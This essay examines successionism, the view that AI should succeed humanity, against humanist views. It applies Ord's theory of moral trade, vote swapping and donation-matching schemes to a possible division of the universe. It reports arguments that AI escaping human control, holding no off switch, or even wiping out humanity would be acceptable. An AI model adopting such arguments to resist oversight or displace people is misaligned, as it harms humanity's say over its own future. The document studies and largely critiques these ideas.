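# Moral trade between those who want human survival and those who welcome AI successors

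## Who wants humanity to survive, and who welcomes AI successors?

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability in nearly every field. People disagree about what should happen to humanity if those companies succeed. Most want humans to survive and keep a meaningful say in their own future. Here, "humanist" means anyone who holds that view, whatever else they believe. A smaller number, usually called successionists, would welcome AI systems taking humanity's place as the main heirs of the future, whether or not any humans survive.

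The two camps could fight for everything, or they might strike a bargain, for instance by dividing space between them or sharing a society on agreed terms. Philosophers call such a deal a moral trade, which is an exchange that is possible because the parties' moral views differ and that each party judges an improvement. Whether the two camps have anything to trade depends on what they want and why, and people within each camp differ on both.

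At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sigal Samuel writes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing. Since 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon has promoted effective accelerationism, a movement that wants advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. By late 2026 the heads of AI companies had to say publicly where they stood on AI replacing humanity.

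### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) argues that humans should arrange their own extinction once they can build artificial creatures whose lives are much better than human lives.

He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, the capacity for joy and the ability to love. He also assumes that people will find it fairly easy to leave out what makes human lives go badly, because they can design these minds from scratch. Humans age, crave what they cannot have and treat one another cruelly because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy.

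Shiller adds a moral rule to these assumptions, the Future Beneficence Principle. It says that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. The last clause is there because any large policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people will exist. A woman born into a polluted world cannot complain that a cleaner policy would have made her better off, because under that policy she would never have been born. Most of us still think the pollution was wrong. Shiller infers that the quality of future lives counts, whoever turns out to live them, and he finds no sound way to separate a duty not to worsen the future from a duty to improve it. He also argues that almost every far-reaching policy does some harm to somebody later on, so a morality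 that weighed only harms would forbid nearly all of them.

Shiller's case for human extinction also depends on scarcity. He writes that resources are finite, and that the effort, land, energy and raw materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures more efficiently and at a higher level of well-being. He wants "our planet's resources" to go to them. He therefore argues for the Artificial Replacement Thesis, that once such creatures are possible, humans should engineer their own extinction to free up the resources they use.

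Without that premise about one planet, the argument supports creating happy artificial people but doesn't count against the humans who live beside them. If the available resources were far larger than the Earth's, surviving humans would still use some of them, but a much smaller share.

Shiller's conclusion is also milder than its name suggests. He rules out force against living people and doesn't ask anyone to die. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and accepts that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle people to keep having children.

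Shiller considers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He agrees, but says designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles are good for them, and that evolution is unlikely to have given humans the right amount of hardships such as cancer. The second is that humans could perfect themselves instead. He thinks this may be possible, but repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair is probably harder than starting afresh, and perfected humans would still need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, but adds that keeping "a token number of human beings" in small communities would be in the spirit of his proposal. This concession matters for any bargain because it shows that even a philosopher who argues for extinction can accept a small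 number of survivors.

Shiller accepts that some readers will take the article as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He finds it very reasonable to doubt that anyone will ever be able to tell whether an artificial mind is conscious. But he thinks this doubt is a precarious defense for anyone who finds the conclusion abhorrent, since a better science of the mind could resolve it.

### Sutton, Faggella and the worthy successor

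Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, his field's most prestigious prize, in March 2025, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In an interview with David A. Price of the *Wall Street Journal*, which Landymore summarises, Sutton compared making AI to having children. He said parents would not want a button that switched off a child who did the wrong thing, yet most discussion of AI assumes that people must have one for AI. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. According to the longer extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct. He thought humans were the most interesting part of the universe for now, but that if they really were "holding the universe back", their passing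 would be OK.

The comparison with children gives a decent reason to doubt that anyone may keep a thinking being under permanent control, but a much weaker reason to accept death at that being's hands, since parents who let their children grow up free do not give up their own right to live. To justify accepting human extinction, Sutton needs a separate idea, that the universe can be better or worse as a whole and that humans have no special claim on it. Even then, he says only that humanity's passing would be acceptable if humans stood in the way of something better, which leaves open how anyone would find out whether they did.

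Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a following around the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to an account carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, he described this successor at a gathering in a San Francisco mansion as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future path of life.

Faggella held another symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and Samuel attended it for Vox. He told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries this flame now but may not be its best carrier. He asked why people should stop AI if it could take the flame much further and experience bliss and kinds of moral value that they cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly. The guests included staff of Anthropic, Google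 DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that advise the US government. Samuel concludes that the view is no longer fringe, but attendance is weak evidence of agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Shiller cares about how much well-being a given stock of resources can produce, while Faggella cares more about the range and heights that experience can reach. Both need the successor to be conscious, so an AI that seized the world and felt nothing would be a catastrophe for both. Successionists of this sort have as much reason as humanists to fear such an AI. Verdon's movement trusts in what he sees as the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, and it is less clear that he would object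 to a successor that felt nothing.

### What successionists want for the humans who are left

Some successionists want humanity to die out, or at least don't object. Over drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems have trained on human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) cites the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who thinks that making successors may be what humanity is for, and writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Davis likens humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further role. In October 2026 Musk used the same image, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?*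 (Torres 2026) reports that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, but the sentence applies equally to a future in which humans survive and remain on Earth.

Others want people alive and well cared for, with AI in charge. They favor a handoff (many writers say "handover"), a deliberate transfer of the most important decisions from humans to AI systems. Teslo gives the blogger Scott Alexander as an example. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned (that it reliably shared their values), Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity than keep giving it orders. Most supporters of a handoff would reject the label "successionist" because they work hard to prevent human extinction. But they would give up the meaningful say that humanists insist on, and in the world they describe, AIs are the main heirs of the future.

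Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Faggella interviewed for his podcast The Trajectory, takes a still milder position. He uses the successionists' phrase "worthy successor" to mean a wiser civilisation, with AI among the tools that help people become better thinkers, which most humanists would welcome.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label hides another group, people who reject replacement by alien machines but hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with AI or uploading their minds to computers. The investor Peter Thiel seems to belong to this group. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts how the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes and explained that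 he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

Two people can agree that humanity must survive while one works toward an outcome the other dreads, because they may define "humanity" differently. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, a superintelligence could kill every living person without causing human extinction, because the superintelligence would count as humanity.

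### Three reasons to want humanity to survive

The simplest humanist reason for wanting humanity to survive is that killing everyone alive now would be a monstrous wrong, which one can see without any theory about the value of the species. Torres observes that nearly everybody accepts this, including most of those who would like humanity to die out. Some people, including Torres with some qualifications, think human extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. On this view, a violent takeover would be plainly wrong, but there is no objection to Shiller's slow decline as long as people really do choose it.

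Jan Kulveit writes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so in practice AI succession would have to come by force or trickery. His objection is based on consent, so it would no longer apply if humanity freely changed its mind.

Another reason to want humanity to survive is attachment to one's own kind. Nina Panickssery, in *why i am not a successionist*, grants the successionists' usual objection that a definition of moral value requiring biological humans would be hard to justify, but her case doesn't depend on such a definition. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not have them sterilised or killed to make way for people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She feels the same about her species. She would accept distant descendants as different from us as we are from chimpanzees, if each generation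 grew out of the last and endorsed the next. The succession she rejects is more like a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

Shiller expects this response and distrusts it. He says attachments of this kind also produce bias in favour of one's own sex, subculture or race. The comparison has some force. People also have inborn urges to hurt their rivals, which they rightly try to control, so a preference does not become respectable merely because it evolved. But a mother who feeds her own child first is not a bigot. She would be something like one if she took food from the neighbour's child or held that the child didn't matter. Panickssery does neither, and objects that successionists treat her preference as if it did not exist and then tell her to be happy about the outcome.

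Other humanists argue that a future without human values would contain little worth having. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that to value something is in part to want it to last. If humans vanish, so do singing and dancing, intimate friendship, family celebrations, jokes and small kindnesses. Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, imagines the long-term future as a fistfight between Nietzsche, Alan Turing, the mystic Teilhard de Chardin and Shakespeare, and finds only Shakespeare's version "not obviously horrible". Samuel holds that value is always value *to* someone, so there is no cosmic vantage point from which AI could be worth more than people. Kulveit, more cautiously, argues that nobody understands consciousness or meaning well enough to know what replacing humans would destroy.

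Evidence could affect this last argument, but not Panickssery's. If the successors sang, joked and loved their friends, most of the losses on Scheffler's list would not occur, and Shiller simply assumes that well-designed successors would do such things. A humanist might answer that she values *this* music and *these* families, and that equivalents won't do. She may be right, but her answer again rests on attachment.

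Humanists differ on how much control they want humans to keep, and for how long. Somebody who cares only about the rights of living people might settle for safety and comfort. Teslo would not, because she sees a well-kept population whose direction is "no longer ours to decide" as a dystopia, and she cannot see what democracy would mean there. Hoel wants there to be humans forever. Kulveit would let some future version of humanity hand over power if it had first become much wiser than the present one, and Panickssery allows that if extinction were close to inevitable, building a worthy successor would be worth trying. The stricter demands may require large sacrifices. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) knows of only one plan that avoids a handoff without being at least as doomed as one, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

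### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit's essay is mostly about why successionist ideas catch on, rather than whether they are right. He treats ideas as mutating, competing and surviving much as genes do. Relieving a painful tension in people's minds can help an idea spread.

Many people who build AI know the arguments that it might kill everyone, but they also need to think of themselves as good. Even without disaster, the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is dreadful to think about. People also want to be on the winning side of history, and warnings about AI clash with what they have learned from the last few centuries, that technology generally makes life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions by making AI's builders heroes and the ending happy. According to Kulveit, it combines ideas that already existed: contempt for human failings, the campaign against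 speciesism, the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children", and talk of inevitable progress. Chatbots may now be adding to its appeal, since some users come away from them believing that the chatbots are conscious and deserve rights.

The theory is psychologically plausible, and Kulveit's quotations fit it, but he chose them to illustrate it, so they can't test it. He does make one testable prediction, that the pull grows stronger the closer a person is to the development of advanced AI.

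Successionism might still be true even if Kulveit's explanation is right. People can come to a correct belief for comforting reasons, as when a patient trusts a good doctor out of fear. But if AI researchers would drift toward successionism whether or not it was correct, the fact that many clever researchers hold it should persuade nobody. The explanation also doesn't refute any of Shiller's premises, so anyone who rejects his conclusion still has to say which of them is false. Kulveit says he is setting truth aside, and gives his counter-arguments in an appendix. One reader objected that he had the order backwards, and that somebody could write nearly the same essay about the people who warn of AI disaster. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping worries about that set of ideas too.

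### How many people hold each view

There are few good figures on how many people hold each view, and most of the figures people cite are impressions. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who knows the industry well, told the *Wall Street Journal* that few people think humans should get out of the way, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Panickssery believes that a large fraction of the AI safety community, which works to prevent AI catastrophes, would endorse humanity's replacement by a sufficiently good AI. Some of her readers in that community flatly denied this.

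Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handoff to AI, with a higher share inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published the estimate, which is an informed guess about the people she was meeting rather than the result of a survey. It includes people who want humanity to survive. Teslo's impression is that few people support successionism proper.

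*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Blue Rose Research polled slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI's builders have in mind, and found that Americans do not see these visions of utopia as positive. Williams cites the same results when he calls the handoff "extremely unpopular". The questions were about utopias rather than succession, and answers to questions this unfamiliar can shift with the wording. Still, people who dislike the idea of living comfortably under AI rule are unlikely to welcome being replaced by AI.

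In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied that he or his company supports a handoff. Williams does not believe him, citing Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handoff is deeply unwanted but have no better plan.

Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described the underlying split in April 2026 while answering readers' questions online. He wrote that some people hold a "humanity forever" view. To them, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of everything we care about, even if the successors reflected deeply and did nothing morally offensive. Others think that a great future must be radically different from humanity today, and he named Faggella's worthy successor as one version of this view. Both sides want to prevent the obvious catastrophes,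 but they may disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards. Moorhouse thought there might be an "opportunity for trade and compromise" between them.

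## What is moral trade?

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that if humanity reaches a mostly great future, it will most likely be because people partly agree about ethics and trade or compromise over the rest. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out the basic theory in *Moral Trade* (2015). He compares moral trade to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. Moral traders gain in the same way from differences in their moral views.

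He gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight global poverty, but he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and that Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities, will give them 1 per cent of her income. Either can call it off at any time. By eating vegetarian dishes he already enjoys, Paul raises several hundred dollars a year for a cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

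Victoria and Paul care about different things, so their aims hardly conflict. In Ord's other example, the two people's aims directly conflict. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity to fight a bill in Congress, and her co-worker Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000 instead. This shared view lets them trade even though they still disagree completely about guns.

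Ord's definition covers only trades made possible by differences in moral views, so it leaves out some deals that do good. If one charity swaps a car for another charity's help with its website, both may think the world is better for it, but they could make the same trade even if their moral views were identical, because they need different things. Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties think the result is morally better, as in his two examples, and mixed otherwise. If Victoria paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because the stranger would do it for the money. If people gave up control to AI in exchange for comfort and long life, that trade would also be mixed if they accepted for their own sake.

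### Scoring the options

Ord pictures a possible trade on a graph. Each point is something the two parties could do, separately or together. Higher points are better on the first party's moral view, and points further right are better on the second's.

Suppose that, in the gun case, Rebecca assigns 10 points to $1,000 spent against the bill, −10 to $1,000 spent for it, and 4 to $1,000 given to Oxfam. Christopher swaps the scores for and against the bill but also gives Oxfam a 4.

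| What they do | Rebecca's score | Christopher's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay for the fight over the bill | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to Oxfam | 8 | 8 |
| Rebecca pays for the fight, Christopher gives to Oxfam | 14 | −6 |
| Christopher pays for the fight, Rebecca gives to Oxfam | −6 | 14 |

An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. Both parties paying for the fight is not Pareto optimal, because both giving to Oxfam is better on both views. The other three options are Pareto optimal, but not all of them are possible deals. Without an agreement, both parties would pay for the fight, and neither will freely accept anything worse than this default. The possible deals are therefore the points above and to the right of the default, and the only one here is for both to give to Oxfam. Each party's surplus is the distance from the default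 to the deal along that party's axis, which is 8 points in this case.

Rebecca's 8 points and Christopher's 8 points have no common unit, so nobody can add them up or conclude that the two gain equally. When several deals are better than the default, the parties still have to agree on one, and they may lose much of the possible surplus while bargaining.

The trade can also work when the two disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then loses only 5 points from Christopher's gift, so her default rises from 0 to 5, still less than the 8 she gets from trading. Ord calculates that under these assumptions the trade makes sense for anyone who thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own lobbyists. Their planned donations don't have to be equal either. If Christopher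 had planned to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000, and his other $9,000 would still go to gun control.

A deal can still fail if a humanist or successionist expects to win outright without one, because they may then see no gain in an offer that a neutral observer would find generous.

### Lotteries and side payments

Sometimes no option is better than the default for both parties. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate good causes. They would achieve much more by working together, but each thinks the other's project is less valuable. Suppose working alone is worth 4 to each of them, and working together is worth 10 to the person whose project they choose and 3 to the other. Whichever project they choose, one of them would get 3 instead of 4, and so would refuse.

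If they meet every week, they can take turns. If they have only one afternoon, they can toss a coin and both work on the winner's project. Before the toss, each can expect 6.5, the average of 10 and 3, which is more than 4. With these numbers, both would also gain in expectation from an unfair coin, as long as the first person's chance of winning is between one in seven and six in seven.

They could also work on the first person's project, and she could make a side payment by moving some of her charitable giving for the year to a charity he chooses. If she loses 1 point by doing this and he gains 3, she ends up with 9 and he ends up with 6. A lottery that gave her 9 would leave him with 4, no better than staying at home to work on his own project. If the money mattered more to her than to him, they could work on his project and he could pay her. Ord finds that one of these two arrangements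 will be better than the lottery unless the value of the payments changes sharply with their size.

A lottery appeals only to people who can accept losing it. The loser on Sunday drops by only one point, but a humanist who lost a coin toss over human survival would lose nearly everything she cares about. Side payments therefore look like the more promising tool for the two camps.

### Who can take part?

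Moral trade is easiest for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They generally don't care who brings about a good result, so Victoria can count Paul's meatless dinners as a gain, just as she counts her own.

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. They can't accept a trade that requires them to violate one of these limits, which philosophers call side constraints. If Victoria thought eating meat was wrong in itself, she couldn't agree to eat a steak so that three other people would give up meat. None of Ord's examples require this kind of violation, and he expects that plenty of trades would remain. A humanist with a constraint against killing could not help carry out a trade that involved killing, though she could give up territory or money. A successionist who thought it wrong to hold an off switch over a thinking being would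 refuse a trade that required one.

A deontologist might also object that a gift has no moral worth if the giver makes it only to keep a bargain. Ord answers that persuading the giver may still have worth, and that a theory would be strange if it implied that a world in which the poor get help is in no way better. Societies also use the threat of prison to deter murder, and few people object that this gives potential murderers the wrong reason not to kill.

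Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, seems a harder case, since offering someone a reward to act compassionately isn't obviously compassionate. Ord appeals to Aristotle, who thought people become just by doing just things, even if they first do them for the wrong reasons. Paul might likewise become kinder to animals by living as if he already were, but Ord offers no evidence that adopting a diet as part of a trade changes anyone's character.

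The parties can even hold the same moral theory. If Mary and Susan both believe that people should put their own families first, they have duties to different families, and Ord counts this as a difference that can support a trade. Panickssery's attachment to her own species would qualify in the same way. She could bargain on behalf of humans without first showing that they matter more than other beings.

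### Persuasion, consensus and splitting the difference

Moral trade makes use of a disagreement instead of removing it, as persuasion does. If Victoria convinced Paul that animals matter, he would give up meat without asking for anything in return. A humanist can therefore bargain with successionists while thinking them completely wrong, and without hoping to convert them.

Moral trade also differs from an alliance. A utilitarian and a Hindu may campaign together for vegetarianism for different reasons, but neither has to give the other anything, because both already want the same result. John Rawls called an agreement that each side accepts for instrumental reasons a modus vivendi. He contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same arrangement on their own moral grounds. He thought a consensus could outlast a shift in power and a modus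 vivendi might not. A moral trade is closer to a modus vivendi, since Paul has no reason of his own to avoid meat once Victoria stops paying.

Splitting the difference means dividing the thing in dispute, for instance by passing half of the gun bill. A trade can do better if each side gives up what it values least. Brian Tomasik (2013) made this argument in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, two years before Ord's article, with an example close to the conflict between humanists and successionists. In his example, deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it, are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The winner will impose its values on everything within reach. Each side has an even chance of winning, and scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected score is 50.

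If the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, the welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the large animals don't need, and keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as total victory. Both sides would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. Cutting every habitat in half might have given each side 50, which removes the risk but adds nothing on average. Tomasik invented the figure of 60, so it isn't an estimate of the gains in a real conflict. The gains in his example come from the two sides ranking the animals differently.

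The argument fails for anyone who thinks value grows faster than the resources used to create it. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that doubling the size of a happy brain makes it four times as valuable. This person would value half of all matter at only a quarter of the whole, so they would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

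### Swapping votes

In the 2000 US presidential election, some voters preferred the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, to the Democrat, Al Gore, but put the Republican, George W. Bush, last. In a closely fought state, a vote for Nader might help Bush. Other voters preferred Gore but lived in states where the result was certain. If a Nader supporter in a close state swapped votes with a Gore supporter in a safe one, Gore would gain a vote where it could matter. Nader would lose nothing, because he was aiming for 5 per cent of the national vote, enough to qualify his party for federal funding.

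Coppock (2018) describes how websites for arranging these swaps appeared after the law professor Jamie Raskin proposed the idea in *Slate*. One of them, voteswap2000.com, matched 5,041 people. Four days after it opened, California's secretary of state threatened its owners with prosecution, and they shut down the matching system. Nobody knows how many of them kept their word, because the ballot is secret. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes (Fortune 2016). Nader fell well short of 5 per cent, so the swappers missed both their aims.

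The website owners sued. In *Porter v. Bowen* (Fisher, 2007), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the threat of prosecution had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. California had compared vote swapping to the crime of selling votes. The judges replied that vote sellers make a private profit, while a swapper can gain only a slightly better chance of the election result she wants. They agreed that people could cheat by lying about where they lived or by swapping several times, but found no evidence that anyone had. They also thought that closing the system went further than was needed to prevent fraud.

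Vote swapping returned in 2004, when the site VotePair and groups such as Greens for Kerry promoted it as a way to defeat Bush, according to Orlando Weekly (2004), but he won again. A group called Trump Traders had matched 40,000 voters by the day before the 2016 election, which Donald Trump won. Vote to Survive! (2026) offered swaps for the 2026 midterms.

People who swap votes in this way are near-allies, since both want to keep the same candidate out. Similarly, humanists and many successionists both want to prevent a takeover by an AI that feels nothing. They may find it easier to cooperate on that than to make a deal about what should come afterwards.

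### Cancelling donations

In 2012 the law professor Eric Zolt and two partners designed Repledge, a website to arrange trades between real opponents. It would do for Democrats and Republicans what the onlooker did for Rebecca and Christopher. If supporters of one candidate pledged $1,000 and supporters of the other pledged $700, the site would send $1,400 to charities and the remaining $300 to the first candidate. Zolt called it "Match.com for political opposites" (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012).

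The founders asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether this was legal. One draft of the FEC's *AO 2012-08* (2012) would have allowed the plan, and a rival draft would have forbidden it. The commissioners split three to three, and the site closed before anyone could trade. Ord's account ends there, but the commission approved the plan in November 2015 in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015).

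Eric Neyman's *Getting money out of politics and into charity* reports that the founders never got beyond testing, even with approval. They told him in 2020 that, despite the ruling, political parties would probably sue anyone who took their donations away, and that building such a site would cost around $250,000.

Neyman tried anyway, with a project called Pact. He reports in *Status update* that his team sent about 2,000 emails to campaign donors and got five replies, all from Democrats, three of whom were interested. Unsolicited email is a poor test of demand, but a market for trades between opponents needs both sides, and the team had trouble interesting Republicans from the start. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*, a 2025 post about a similar scheme, Neyman wrote that Pact had ended mostly because it was nobody's first priority.

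Legal trouble explains much of this history, but probably not all of it. Readers of *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations to GiveWell*, a post by the founders of another such scheme, pointed out that people who would have given to charity anyway could pretend to take a side and cancel an opponent's gift for free. Tomasik suggests that each side may overrate its own campaigners, and that some donors give mainly to show which side they are on. These donors lose that chance when their money goes to Oxfam, so a deal that looks good on Ord's graph may leave them no better off.

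Ord finds "strikingly little trade" based on moral differences, even though opposing causes in America raise hundreds of millions or billions of dollars a year. A possible gain is clearly not enough to make strangers trade. Legislators, however, make such trades routinely. A senator who holds the balance of power will support several of the government's bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. She knows the people she is dealing with, expects to need them again, and can usually see how they vote.

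## Could the two camps divide space between them?

Humanists and successionists may be able to divide space because they care most about different parts of it. Most humanists care mainly about Earth and its people. Many successionists want a successor civilisation to achieve as much as possible, and nearly all the matter and energy it could use is far from Earth. The most widely discussed bargain therefore gives humans the region around Earth and AI successors the rest.

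### Where the proposals draw the line

Bostrom described an early version of such a division in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that concludes the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then turn everything within reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom was inclined to keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could thrive for billions of years, while a hundred billion other galaxies could still become hedonium.

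The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes this passage and objects to it. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies cannot excuse it. In his illustration, the preserve supports 10^24 thriving beings, while hedonium would have supported 10^45 even happier ones. He argues that anyone who believed in this morality and still chose the preserve would be committing a wrong far greater than any other in history. He compares excusing that choice because the preserve takes up a small fraction of space to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doubts that it is consistent with taking morality seriously.

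His objection works against a programmer who can freely choose either future. But a successionist who has to bargain may get nothing without a deal. If she values each of 20 billion galaxies equally, giving one up is worthwhile whenever it raises her chance of getting the others by more than about one in 20 billion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought puts the boundary in the same place. They suppose that most people hold common-sense moral views and that a smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a future by the sum of well-being in it. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the total utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Each group gets a future close to the best it can imagine.

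*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, proposes a smaller human territory. Humans would have full control of the solar system "and a big slice of resources", and AIs that reason carefully about ethics would decide how to use everything else. The essay doesn't say how big the slice is or where it lies. It adds that distant resources take a very long time to reach, so people who care little about the far future shouldn't much mind losing them.

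All three versions assume that humanists have satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks human values are like this, observing that people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Someone with linear values, for whom twice the resources are always worth twice as much, would be indifferent between the two. A humanist who wanted human civilisation in every galaxy would lose almost everything under this bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that two sides with linear values would gain much from trading.

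### What successionists would lose

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a spacecraft or light signal that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the limit is 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. The region within that limit contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Ord estimates its total starlight at about 4×10^46 watts, compared with 4×10^37 for the Milky Way and 4×10^26 for the Sun.

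A camp that conceded the Sun would give up one part in 10^20 of the reachable starlight. Conceding the Milky Way would mean giving up about one part in a billion. That is more than the one in 20 billion expected from counting reachable galaxies, because the Milky Way is much brighter than the average galaxy.

Successionists also lose galaxies by waiting. Each year the limit moves inward by about one light year, and about three galaxies become permanently unreachable. Ord estimates the yearly loss at about one part in 5 billion. The table compares this loss with the loss from each concession.

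| What humans keep | Share of the reachable universe | Delay that costs successionists as much |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system, by starlight | 1 in 10^20 | less than two thousandths of a second |
| The Milky Way, counted as one galaxy | 1 in 20 billion | three months |
| The Milky Way, by starlight | 1 in 1 billion | five years |
| The Local Group of 55 galaxies, by number | 1 in 360 million | 14 years |

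On these figures, a successionist who delays departure by one second to argue over the solar system loses about 600 times as much as she could win.

If spacecraft are slower, the Milky Way makes up a larger share of the galaxies they can reach. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. At 80 per cent they could reach 762 million, and at 50 per cent only 116 million. These totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume the probes lose speed as space expands. At the slowest of these speeds, the Milky Way is one galaxy in 116 million. Ord finds that the proportion of reachable galaxies lost with each year of delay is about the same at most speeds, so giving up the Milky Way would then be as large a loss as waiting 43 years.

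Timing therefore matters more to successionists than nearby territory, but the risk of failure matters far more than either. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The reachable universe will take 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent. If fighting humanity carried a 1 per cent risk of ruining the whole project, a successionist with linear values should be willing to wait up to 50 million years to avoid the fight.

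The comparison between waiting and fighting stays the same even when the absolute numbers are enormous. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) cites an estimate that each century of delay forfeits at least 10^46 potential human lives in our supercluster of galaxies alone. That number can make waiting look monstrous, but if a century's delay forfeits that many lives, losing everything forfeits vastly more.

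These calculations assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, has a constant density. Ord says current measurements fit this assumption but have not ruled out the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and successionists would have even less reason to fight over one of them.

### Who owns the launch site?

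The solar system is a tiny part of the reachable universe, but it is the only part anyone can use today. AI successors need its matter and sunlight to travel beyond it, so they would be stranded if a deal simply gave it to humans.

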